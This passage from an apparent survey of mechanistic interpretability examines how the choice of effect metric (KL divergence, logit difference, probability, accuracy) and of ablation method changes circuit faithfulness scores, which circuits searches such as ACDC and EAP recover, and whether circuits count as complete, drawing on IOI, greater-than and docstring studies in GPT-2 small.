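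Changing the ablation can shift scores as much as changing the metric does. For the published IOI circuit, ablating with corrupted values instead of averages lowered the logit-difference score from 0.956 to 0.644 and agreement on correct prompts from 99.5% to 91.2%. It also raised agreement on errors from 15.2% to 40.6%, so the circuit looked less faithful by two measures and more faithful by the third. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, because with only two names to choose from, a circuit that prefers the right one less strongly will reproduce more errors.

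Miller and colleagues found that the IOI logit difference changed in the same direction. It was lower with corrupted values than with averages, clearly when they ablated whole components but not significantly when they ablated edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. The jump in the median score when they ablated edges instead of components, mentioned earlier, is larger than many of the shifts between metrics. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, instead of only those in the circuit, can make a circuit look better than it is. For IOI, the edge test gave the higher score, but a score far above 100% does not indicate a better match.

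Small details of the ablation can also change the score. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score rises with the number of corrupted prompts used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template to get 87%, while Zhang and colleagues used 128 to get 0.956. This may explain part of the difference between the two figures, though Zhang and colleagues also subtracted a floor.

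### Three metrics on the same runs

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison. It computes KL, logit difference and probability difference from the same runs of each circuit, so differences in ablation or prompts can't explain differences between the three scores.

The researchers started from published circuits for IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronyms, and made variants of equal size by swapping some of each circuit's components for others. They scored every variant on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often its answer matched the full model's, except for greater-than, where they counted valid years. If a score ranked one variant above another that did better on the second set, they called the pair misranked.

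When the replacement activations came from other prompts, KL misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of variant pairs, depending on the task. In those pairs, the variant that KL ranked higher was worse by an average of 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points. Misranking was more common among circuits found by four automated search methods, at 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Logit difference and probability difference also misranked pairs, so replacing KL with either wouldn't remove the problem.

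Some of these reversals are probably noise. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three replacement prompts each, or 300 runs. Where KL ranked an IOI variant above the published circuit, the variant was worse by 0.33 points on average, or one run in 300. Two samples of this size would sometimes disagree even on the same metric. Larger reversals are harder to dismiss as noise, and Geng and colleagues counted 333 pairs of variants across the four tasks in which the higher-ranked one was worse by at least 5 points.

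The ablation again had a larger effect in some cases. When the researchers computed KL with zeros as the replacement but left the test of answers unchanged, misranking on greater-than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points. They attribute this to the changed inputs that the circuit's components receive when everything around them is replaced. In support, they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent misrankings, which reversed 96 of them. Because the 100 cases were selected, this shows that changed inputs can cause misranking but not how often they do.

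### Studies that found little difference

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared KL with circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. They generated many circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, by resampling the data and changing the search settings. The two measures were "highly correlated" in all their experiments, so they reported circuit error in the main text and KL in the appendices.

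This is good evidence that the choice between KL and answer agreement often doesn't matter when the circuits differ a lot in quality. It is compatible with the misrankings above, because two measures can correlate strongly over a wide range of circuits and still rank two similar circuits differently. A score that misranks 5% of pairs still ranks the large majority correctly. Both of their measures also compare the circuit with the model's output, so the correlation is weak evidence about logit difference, which a circuit can match on average while giving different answers.

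Wu and colleagues also found that their conclusions didn't change when they used KL. But those conclusions concern the stability of their search method, the use of different circuits for different sentence templates, and the cause of extreme scores on single prompts. All three can hold under KL even if a particular circuit passes a threshold on one metric and fails it on another. The main results use logit difference for some tasks and probability difference for others, so they don't compare these two metrics on one circuit either.

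The rounding errors in KL could have hidden a difference between metrics, but checks by Yang and colleagues make this less likely for GPT-2 small. The 32-bit and 64-bit rankings of edges had a correlation of 1.00 for IOI and 0.97 for greater-than.

### When the verdict changed and when it held

The metrics agreed when a circuit failed badly enough to score a clearly wrong answer above the correct one, as on the worst IOI prompts. KL and answer agreement also tended to rank circuits similarly when the circuits varied widely in quality and the researchers used the same ablation for both metrics.

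Conclusions about faithfulness changed most often when one metric averaged the model's preference over prompts and the other checked its answer on each prompt. The clearest example is the docstring circuits, whose task the model gets wrong about a third of the time. On IOI, where errors are rare, the two kinds of metric agree unless the errors are examined separately. Conclusions also changed when a prompt had several valid answers, such as "21" and "30" in the greater-than task, because a metric can either accept any valid answer from the circuit or require the model's own.

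*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures faithfulness with both KL and accuracy. The evidence here supports using both, but the researchers would not have found the missing IOI errors with either metric unless they had separated the prompts by whether the model answered correctly.

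## Does the metric used in the search decide which circuit is found?

Researchers use a metric to find a circuit as well as to test it. The search usually keeps the model components and connections whose removal changes the metric enough. If the metric doesn't reflect what a component does, the search can leave that component out before anyone tests the circuit.

### How a search uses the metric

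The most direct search method is activation patching. Researchers swap one component's activation between a clean and a corrupted run, record how much the metric changes, and repeat for every component. They can do the same for edges, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, and testing each one takes a separate run of the model.

ACDC also tests edges one at a time, but its deletions accumulate. It replaces each edge's signal with its value on a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge permanently if

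KL(model‖circuit without the edge) − KL(model‖circuit with the edge) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A larger τ usually gives a smaller circuit. Because ACDC tests each edge in whatever remains of the model at that point, the order of testing can affect the result. To search with another metric, Conmy and colleagues put it in place of KL, with its sign reversed if higher values mean better performance.

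Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating every edge's effect from gradients. The score for an edge from component u to component v is

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the metric (again with its sign reversed if necessary), and ∇ᵥL is the slope of L with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The estimate multiplies the change from aᵤ to a′ᵤ by this slope. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges.

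The estimate is poor when the slope at the starting point isn't typical of the whole change. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG blends the corrupted and clean prompts' embeddings in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. The researchers used five blends, the last of which was the clean prompt.

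### Why KL gives plain EAP no signal

EAP can't use KL divergence at all, because the slope of KL on the clean prompt is exactly zero. To see why, let P be the full model's distribution, which stays fixed, and let Q be the distribution after some change, with logits z(t). Since log Q(t) is z(t) minus the log of the summed exponentials, and the probabilities in P add up to 1,

KL(P‖Q) = constant − Σ P(t) z(t) + log Σ exp z(t)

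The derivative with respect to the logit of any token k is

−P(k) + exp z(k) / Σ exp z(t) = Q(k) − P(k)

EAP takes its gradient on the clean prompt before anything has changed, so Q equals P and the derivative is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input of every component is a weighted sum of these derivatives, so it is also zero, and every edge gets a score of 0.

At this point KL is at its minimum. Any change to the output will raise it, but the slope is zero, so it can't be used to estimate by how much. The logit difference avoids this problem because its derivative is always 1 for the right answer's logit and −1 for the wrong one's. EAP-IG can use KL because the blended prompts generally produce different outputs from the clean one, though the last of the five blends still contributes nothing. Activation patching and ACDC can use KL too, because they measure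 the change directly.

### Which heads a probability search misses

Zhang and Nanda tested how the metric affects activation patching on the IOI task. They focused on two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the correct name. The labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

In the main experiment, they replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name. They then restored each head to its clean value, one at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With both logit difference and KL, they detected the same seven heads, including the two negative ones. With probability, they detected six and missed head 11.10.

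Head 11.10 lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.022, which was too little to count. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a negative head needed an effect below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. Because the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, 11.10 removed about three quarters of it and still fell short of the roughly 90% required.

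With three unrelated names, which left even less probability to lose, probability detected neither negative head, while logit difference still detected both. Adding random noise to the repeated name's embedding left a higher starting probability, 0.13, and probability detected both. But the noise also led probability and KL to wrongly flag head 0.10 as harmful, when the original IOI study had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training.

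The table shows how many heads each metric detected when they replaced words or numbers instead of adding noise.

| Task and corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second mention of the repeated name replaced | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| IOI, first mention and correct name replaced | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Greater-than, start year replaced | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Docstring, correct argument replaced | 7 | 2 | 3 |

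The other two metrics also detected every head that probability detected, so the three differ only on the remaining heads. Detecting more heads isn't necessarily better, because the cut-off of two standard deviations is arbitrary. In the second row, though, probability missed two of the three name movers, which are central to the published circuit. KL found all three name movers but neither negative head. The floor that limits probability can't explain why KL missed the negative heads, since KL has no upper limit on how bad a corrupted run can look.

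The metric can also change where in a prompt the important computation seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The summed effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

### What happens when a search drops a negative head

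Leaving out negative heads tends to raise a circuit's later score. Suppose helpful heads add 4.5 to the logit difference and negative heads subtract 1, so the full model's logit difference is 3.5. If the ablation removes the negative heads' effect, a circuit with only the helpful heads scores 4.5/3.5, or 129%.

A score above 100% at least shows that something is wrong. But if the circuit also lacks helpful heads worth 1, the two omissions cancel out, so its logit difference is 3.5 and it scores exactly 100%.

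The patching experiment found the negative heads using logit difference, but ACDC didn't find them at any threshold with the same metric, because the two methods treat the sign of an effect differently. Zhang and Nanda counted large effects in either direction. ACDC deletes any edge whose removal doesn't make the metric sufficiently worse, so it deletes edges that lower the logit difference, since removing them improves the metric.

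With KL, ACDC can keep a negative head, because removing it moves the output away from the full model's, but the change may be small. If only the two names were plausible and the full model's logit difference were 3.56, removing a negative head that lowers the difference by 1 would give a KL of 0.010. Removing a helpful head that raises it by 1 would give 0.019, so the negative head would look about half as important. Conmy and colleagues didn't recover the negative heads at a threshold of 0.0575. They did at about 0.004, but that circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that aren't in the published one.

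A search can avoid this by ranking edges by the absolute size of their effect, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov did. They point out that choosing the highest signed scores instead would give a circuit that performs the task better but omits important parts that hurt performance. But when Conmy and colleagues used absolute values in ACDC, deleting only edges whose removal changed the logit difference little in either direction, it recovered the IOI circuit less well than with the ordinary logit-difference rule.

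They also tried making ACDC match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but found this version unstable. An edge's value then depends on the circuit's logit difference when ACDC reaches that edge. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 and the circuit's is 4.5, deleting an edge that raises the logit difference brings the two closer, so ACDC removes it. If the circuit's were already 3.5, deleting the same edge would move them apart, and ACDC might keep it.

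### KL against task metrics

Conmy and colleagues compared metrics by how well a search using each one recovered the published circuits. They varied the search's settings to get circuits of many sizes, then measured the share of published edges and the share of other edges that each circuit included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for perfect recovery.

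The table gives the areas for ablation with corrupted prompts. The task metrics are logit difference for IOI and docstring, and probability difference for greater-than. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and head importance scoring ranks components by their gradients.

| Search method | Metric | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
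| ACDC | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork probing | KL | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork probing | Task metric | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| Head importance | KL | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| Head importance | Task metric | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

KL works much better than the task metric for ACDC on IOI and greater-than. Subnetwork probing gains from KL only on IOI, and head importance scoring does slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks. The KL results for head importance are hard to interpret because the formula also uses the metric's gradient on the clean prompt, which should be zero for KL. On docstring, the paper's text says that ACDC worked better with the task metric, but its table shows KL slightly ahead.

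Changing the ablation mattered about as much as changing the metric. When ACDC used zeros instead of corrupted activations, its area under the curve for IOI with KL fell from 0.869 to 0.539. With zeros, KL still did better than the task metric on IOI and greater-than, but slightly worse on docstring.

A single run can give a different impression from these averages over many settings. In the paper's main result for greater-than, ACDC used probability difference, the metric with an area of 0.461, yet all 68 edges it selected were in the published circuit.

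Conmy and colleagues recommend KL as the least flawed metric they tried. This is worth taking seriously, partly because the researchers who found the IOI and docstring circuits had used logit difference, so the comparison wasn't set up in KL's favour. But Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are uncertain, and the IOI runs used 50 prompts from a single template.

Recovering the published circuit's nodes also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the published IOI circuit's nodes, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than scored 51%. They therefore compared searches by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. On six tasks, they searched GPT-2 small with KL and with the task metric, but measured every circuit's faithfulness with the task metric.

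Neither metric was best throughout. On IOI, activation patching with logit difference quickly found circuits that scored above 0.8, while the EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at 0.6. This gap did not appear with KL. On the task of naming an object's category, EAP-IG with KL had found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, whereas plain EAP had reached only half that faithfulness. EAP-IG with KL also did better than both searches based on activation patching, which made the researchers suspicious. They warn that its circuit might score so highly because it lacks important heads that make the model worse at the task.

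They later used the smallest circuit for each task that reached 85% faithfulness, and all of these came from activation patching or EAP-IG with KL. For three additional tasks, they used circuits of 200 to 300 edges, all from EAP-IG with KL. A KL search can therefore find small circuits that do well on a metric it didn't optimise.

On subject-verb agreement, the search method mattered more than the metric. Plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP. Every other method found that edge, whether it used KL or the task metric.

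These comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly concern GPT-2 small.

### Searching and scoring with the same metric

If researchers use logit difference both to find a circuit and to evaluate it, the score partly measures how well the search optimised logit difference. Testing on new prompts guards against a circuit that fits only the prompts used in the search, but not against one that scores well because of what the metric ignores, since the metric ignores the same aspects of the model's output on new prompts.

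In the task-metric searches on IOI, some of the smaller circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

Scoring a circuit with a metric that the search didn't optimize gives some separate evidence of its faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues scored several docstring circuits with a second metric. They had found each circuit by searching with KL divergence, by searching with logit difference, or by following the published description.

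| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL search, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Logit-difference search, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Published heads, all connections between them | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Published heads, specified connections only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| KL search, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

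The circuit from the logit-difference search has about a fifth as many edges as the 464-edge circuit and scores better on both logit difference and KL. The search selected for logit difference but not directly for low KL, so the better KL is more convincing evidence that the circuit resembles the model.

The second metric also shows what kind of error a circuit makes. It shows that the 258-edge circuit, with a KL of 0.33, favours the right answer more strongly than the model does (0.58 against 0.48), and that the 34-edge circuit, with a KL of 1.2, favours the wrong answer on average. The KL values alone don't show either error. The table doesn't show which metric is better to search with, because no two searches with different metrics produced circuits of similar size.

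Here the two metrics rank all the circuits in the same order, unlike logit difference and answer agreement in the 2026 docstring comparison described in the previous section.

A second metric can't remove all circularity, because both metrics usually score the same outputs under the same ablation. As a different check, Conmy and colleagues ran the searches on networks with scrambled weights. A search that finds good circuits in a scrambled network could probably make almost any network appear to contain one. On the task of continuing repeated patterns, every method reached a much lower KL in the trained network than in the scrambled one, which is reassuring. However, with zero ablation, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring could also improve their KL in the scrambled network, so a low KL from those searches is weaker evidence that the circuit is real.

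### A known algorithm with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit depends on the test even when the model's circuit is already known. They used Tracr, which compiles a small program directly into a transformer's weights, without any training. Testing searches on such a model may therefore not settle which metric is right.

One of their compiled models computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "a x b x", the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The attention head in the model's second layer has an edge from the input, and it uses this edge only for each character's position.

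For the same program and weights, whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. Replacing the edge's signal with its value on another prompt changes nothing important, because the third character is third in every prompt, so the edge doesn't belong. The edge does belong if the ablation sets the signal to zero, because that destroys the position information and the model fails.

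Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but ablated with values from other prompts during the search. ACDC's area was 0.679 for this model and 0.200 for another compiled model, which reverses lists. Both areas rose to 1.000 when ACDC ablated with zeros. Miller and colleagues kept the values from other prompts but removed from the reference circuits the edges that aren't needed under this ablation. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did their edge-based versions of the other two methods. The searches had appeared to fail because the reference circuits assumed a different ablation.

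Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric. The Tracr experiment supports this directly only for the ablation, but a similar argument applies to the metric. For the IOI circuit, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

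For the first purpose, a search needs both an ablation that disrupts the mechanism and a metric that responds when it is gone. A search using zero ablation and logit difference would still drop heads that raise both names equally, because logit difference ignores them. Switching to KL doesn't help if the ablation preserves what such a head does since, as Zhang and Nanda note, a head that the intervention doesn't affect won't show up on any metric.

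## Does the metric change whether a circuit counts as complete?

A circuit can match the model's output closely and still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues showed this with a simpler version of their IOI circuit, without backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, whereas the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, so the simpler circuit was slightly more faithful. But when Wang and colleagues disabled some of the simpler circuit's heads in both the circuit and the full model, the model did much better because it still had the backup heads.

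Completeness tests look for omissions of this kind. Researchers use two formal definitions, and both depend on an effect metric.

### Disabling the same parts in the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues choose a set K of nodes from the circuit C, ablate it in both the circuit and the full model M, and compare the results:

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The circuit is complete if this gap is small for every K. When K is empty, the gap is the difference between the circuit and the model, so a circuit has to be faithful to be complete.

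Testing every K is impractical, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore chose sets in three ways:

- at random;
- by taking a whole class of heads, such as all the name movers;
- by a greedy search that added one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

The gaps were small for the random sets and the whole classes, which suggested that the 26-head circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness score is coincidentally also 87%.) One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the greedy sets. The simpler circuit had similarly large gaps under the greedy search, so only the tests on random sets and whole classes separated the two circuits.

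### Removing the circuit and testing the rest

The other definition requires only one ablation. Marks and colleagues ablate the whole circuit and calculate the faithfulness of its complement:

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

As before, m is the average metric and ∅ is the fully ablated model. A lower "completeness" score is better, down to the ideal of 0, where the complement does no better than the fully ablated model.

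The numerator is the gap from the first definition, without the absolute value, when K is the whole circuit. The complement test therefore checks only one of the many sets that Wang and colleagues require, and it can miss an omission that another set would reveal. Suppose a model needs head S to identify the right name and either B1 or B2 to copy it. The circuit {S, B1} is faithful. Removing it leaves only B2, which can't do the task alone, so the complement scores a perfect 0. Removing only B1 reveals that the circuit omits B2, because the model still works but the circuit fails. Similarly, the simpler IOI circuit might pass the complement test because removing it also removes the heads that identify which name the backups should copy.

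The complement test can also pass a circuit that does nothing by itself. If a task requires both A1 and A2, removing A1 alone destroys the behaviour, so the circuit {A1} gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore normally report the complement's score alongside faithfulness.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses a variant that measures how far the output moves from the full model's when the circuit is removed, so a larger number is better. According to the paper, its scores are not interchangeable with those of Wang and colleagues.

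### How the metric changes the size of the gap

Suppose a task has only two plausible answers, and a researcher removes a set K from both the model and the circuit. The table compares two possible results.

| After removing K | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Gap in logit difference | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Gap in probability of the right answer | 0.18 | 0.016 |
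| KL from model to circuit | 0.070 | 0.011 |
| Gap in accuracy | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the circuit and the model is two and a half times larger in case B when measured in logits, but more than ten times larger in case A when measured in probability, because probability saturates at high logit differences. Case A also looks worse under KL divergence. Accuracy shows no gap in either case, because the circuit and the model both still prefer the right answer.

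A researcher who allowed gaps of up to 1 logit would accept case A and reject case B, while one who allowed gaps of up to 0.05 in probability would accept B and reject A. The two cases could come from the same circuit with different choices of K. In that case, a search for the worst set would pick case B's set if it used logit difference and case A's if it used probability. The metric therefore also influences which omissions a researcher investigates.

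A gap as large as 3.09 logits would usually be visible in probability too. For example, logit differences of 3.3 and 0.2 correspond to probabilities of 0.96 and 0.55. The choice of metric matters more when judging the IOI circuit on the random sets and whole classes, where the gaps were small enough to suggest completeness.

The complement test depends on the metric just as much. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 3.56 logits on every prompt, and the complement still prefers it by 0.5. If the fully ablated model has no preference and only the two names are plausible, the share of the behaviour that remains is

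- 14% by logit difference;
- 26% by probability;
- 36% by KL, as a share of the distance between the fully ablated model and the full one;
- 100% by accuracy, since every answer is still right.

By logit difference, the circuit contains most of the mechanism. By accuracy, removing it had no effect.

KL can also overstate completeness. Suppose a circuit's complement gave the same output as circuit 1 in the earlier four-token example, ranking "the" first but keeping the full preference for "Mary" over "John". Removing the circuit would have left that preference intact, but the KL of 1.37 would make the circuit look essential.

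### Why backup parts make a faithful circuit incomplete

When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads took over. The researchers kept eight of these as backups, using an arbitrary cut-off for the size of the effect. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Part of the recovery came from the negative heads, which opposed the right name less strongly after the ablation. One of them, head 10.7, began to support it.

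*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes backups as an OR gate, in which any one of several inputs is enough. When a search corrupts one edge at a time in a clean run, removing the first of two interchangeable edges has no measured effect, so the search may delete that edge and keep only the other. If the edges are perfect substitutes, using a different metric won't help, because none of the logits change. The paper therefore adds a search that starts from a corrupted run and restores edges. Restoring either of the interchangeable edges changes the output, so this search finds both.

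Redundancy may also explain why repeated searches find different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran 75 searches on a copying task in five Pythia models, using prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in function. The paper suggests that when computation can take several routes, small differences in the prompts can determine which route a search keeps.

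The metric matters when a backup replaces only part of the lost effect. Suppose that, once a main head is disabled, a backup contributes 3 logits and the other heads contribute 2. The model then has a logit difference of 5, and a circuit without the backup has 2. They differ by 3 in logits and 0.11 in probability, but their accuracy is the same. Someone using accuracy alone would conclude that the circuit was complete.

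Researchers disagree about whether a circuit should have to include backups. In their post, Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin call the requirement a design decision with arguments on both sides. Backups matter for predicting what the model does when parts of it are disabled, but they matter less for explaining how an undamaged model answers if they are mostly inactive then.

The post illustrates the requirement with a toy model. Node A does half of a task, and either B1 or B2 can do the other half, although B1 normally keeps B2 inactive. The circuit {A, B1} scores 1, the same as the full model. Disabling B1 lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 but leaves the model's at 1, so the circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition. It also fails the complement test, because B2 alone scores 0.5. Unlike head S in the earlier example, B2 can do part of the task without the circuit.

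### Parts that oppose the right answer

In the previous section's example, helpful heads add 4.5 logits, a negative head subtracts 1, and the search kept only the helpful heads.

With nothing else removed, the circuit scores 4.5 and the model 3.5. With all the helpful heads removed, the circuit scores 0 and the model −1. The gap is 1 logit both times, but in probability it grows from 0.018 to 0.23. A researcher who used probability would hardly notice the missing head until the helpful ones were removed. Accuracy shows no gap at first, but after the removal the model is always wrong while the circuit scores both answers equally.

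In the complement test, only the negative head remains, so the score is −1/3.5, or −29%. The ideal is 0, so a negative score correctly shows that the circuit is missing something, but a reader who assumes that lower is always better would mistake it for an improvement.

The distance-based variant gives a more misleading result. If the circuit included the negative head, removing the circuit would leave no preference between the names, and the KL from the full model would be 0.56. If the circuit omits that head, the complement favours the wrong name and the KL rises to 1.15. The KL also nearly doubles when calculated in the other direction. Since a larger distance counts as more complete, the circuit that omits the head scores about twice as high. Reporting the complement's signed logit difference would reveal the problem.

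### A circuit that becomes complete when a part is removed

Niels and Iván also describe a model in which node A does the task perfectly. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds all three outputs. The constants normally cancel, but the result is useless if only one of them is present. The post assumes zero ablation and gives the score F for each circuit. The complement scores below follow from those values.

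| Circuit | F of circuit | F of complement | Wang and colleagues' definition | Complement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | 0 | Complete | Complete |
| A | 1 | 0 | Complete | Complete |
| A, −1 | 0 | 0 | Incomplete | Complete |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | Incomplete | Complete |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | Incomplete | Incomplete |

The circuit {A, −1} is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition, but removing −1 makes it complete. This is odd, because an incomplete circuit ought to need something added. It happens because their definition of completeness includes faithfulness, and {A, −1} is not faithful.

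The complement test avoids that oddity but passes the circuit {−1}, which contains only a useless constant. Removing the constant breaks the model, so the test counts it as essential.

Both results depend on the ablation. Replacing a constant with its average changes nothing, so {A, −1} would work perfectly under mean ablation. The results can also depend on the metric. If an uncancelled constant shifted the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount, the logit difference would not change and {A, −1} would count as complete. But if the constant also made "the" the most likely word, the circuit would fail under full-vocabulary accuracy or KL.

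### Does every part of the circuit need to be there?

Wang and colleagues also test for minimality, meaning that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each node v, they look for a set K of other circuit nodes that makes v's contribution visible:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

A node belongs in the circuit if this score is high for at least one K. Every head in the IOI circuit scored at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, though some only just did. For example, with the name movers and negative heads already disabled, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

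The published values show how a different metric could change which heads seem important.

| Head removed | Logit difference before | After | Change in logits | Approximate change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7, a negative head | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 8.10, which steers attention away from the repeated name | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

In each row, the researchers had already disabled the other heads of the same class. Head 10.7 has a larger effect on logit difference, but head 8.10 has about seven times as large an effect on probability as head 10.7. The probabilities are rough because the calculation treats only two names as plausible and uses the average logit difference instead of each prompt's own.

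Another weakness of the definition is that it checks nodes one at a time. In the toy model with constants, all three nodes together count as minimal because removing either constant alone breaks the model, even though A does the whole task when both are removed. If the two constants were treated as one node, that node would be unnecessary and the full model would no longer be minimal. Niels and Iván point out that dividing a model more finely can therefore make a non-minimal circuit minimal.

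### What researchers have measured

Direct evidence that the choice of metric changes the verdict is more limited for completeness than for faithfulness. Much of the published work reports completeness with a single metric.

Marks and colleagues used the logit difference between two verb forms. In Pythia-70M, ablating a few features from their circuits eliminated performance on subject-verb agreement, while doing the same with neurons took hundreds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition and metric to Llama 3.1 8B. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is strong evidence about how that model chooses between forms such as "is" and "are", but the logit difference doesn't measure whether the complement still predicts that a verb comes next.

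*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also follows the protocol of Marks and colleagues. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses completeness to measure whether the circuit is necessary. It tests the connections inside the circuit separately, because faithfulness and completeness reflect only the model's final performance.

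*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reports two metrics, KL and accuracy. It compares circuits found by ordinary searches with those found by searching in both directions, on IOI, greater-than and a syntactic agreement task in GPT-2 small. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the circuits found by two-way searches did more damage by both metrics. This suggests that the choice between KL and accuracy doesn't change which kind of search finds more complete circuits. But the two-way searches were designed to recover backups, so the circuits may have differed enough for most metrics to agree. The comparison also leaves out logit difference, so it can't show the disagreements in the examples above.

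The paper also gives lower variability as a reason to prefer the complement test. For circuits found by ACDC in five runs, the score based on random sets K had a standard deviation of 1.6 with five sets and 0.6 with thirty, compared with 0.13 for the complement test. The complement test varies less partly because it involves no sampling, and it would vary just as little if it consistently missed a backup. Random sets aren't a full test of the original definition either, since in the IOI study only the greedy search found the large gaps.

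The ablation method also affects completeness. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation led to much more complete circuits than activation patching. Patching made good scores easier to get, but the resulting circuits were less satisfactory on inspection.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity together.

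## Which metrics should be reported together, and how should disagreement be read?

Once a model has run, researchers can compute many metrics from the same stored logits. They still have to decide which to report and what to conclude when the metrics conflict.

### What researchers recommend

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability, because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. They also consider KL divergence a reasonable choice for finding circuits. Their experiments restored clean activations in a corrupted run, and they left the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, to future work. Most faithfulness tests work in the reverse direction, so the experiments support the advice more directly for finding circuits than for testing a finished one.

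Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics, since running the model takes far longer than computing a metric. They suggest a large table with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric, including at least one metric that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. Measurements inside the model can also serve as metrics, they note, such as how much attention a name mover head pays to the right name. When metrics conflict, they trust logit difference the most. They are more willing to use accuracy when testing a finished circuit, because whether the model gets the answer right is in some sense what researchers care about. Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the papers' shared preference for logit difference doesn't come from two independent groups.

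Conmy and colleagues prefer KL because it penalises any departure from the model's output and doesn't require specifying a wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda accept the first advantage but point out that KL also registers variation researchers may not care about. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit. It adds KL to its accuracy scores because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the full model's output. Its main KL compares the circuit with the retrained model, and separate checks compare it with the original. Both comparisons are needed because a circuit could match the retrained model perfectly even if the training had changed the behaviour the researchers set out to explain.

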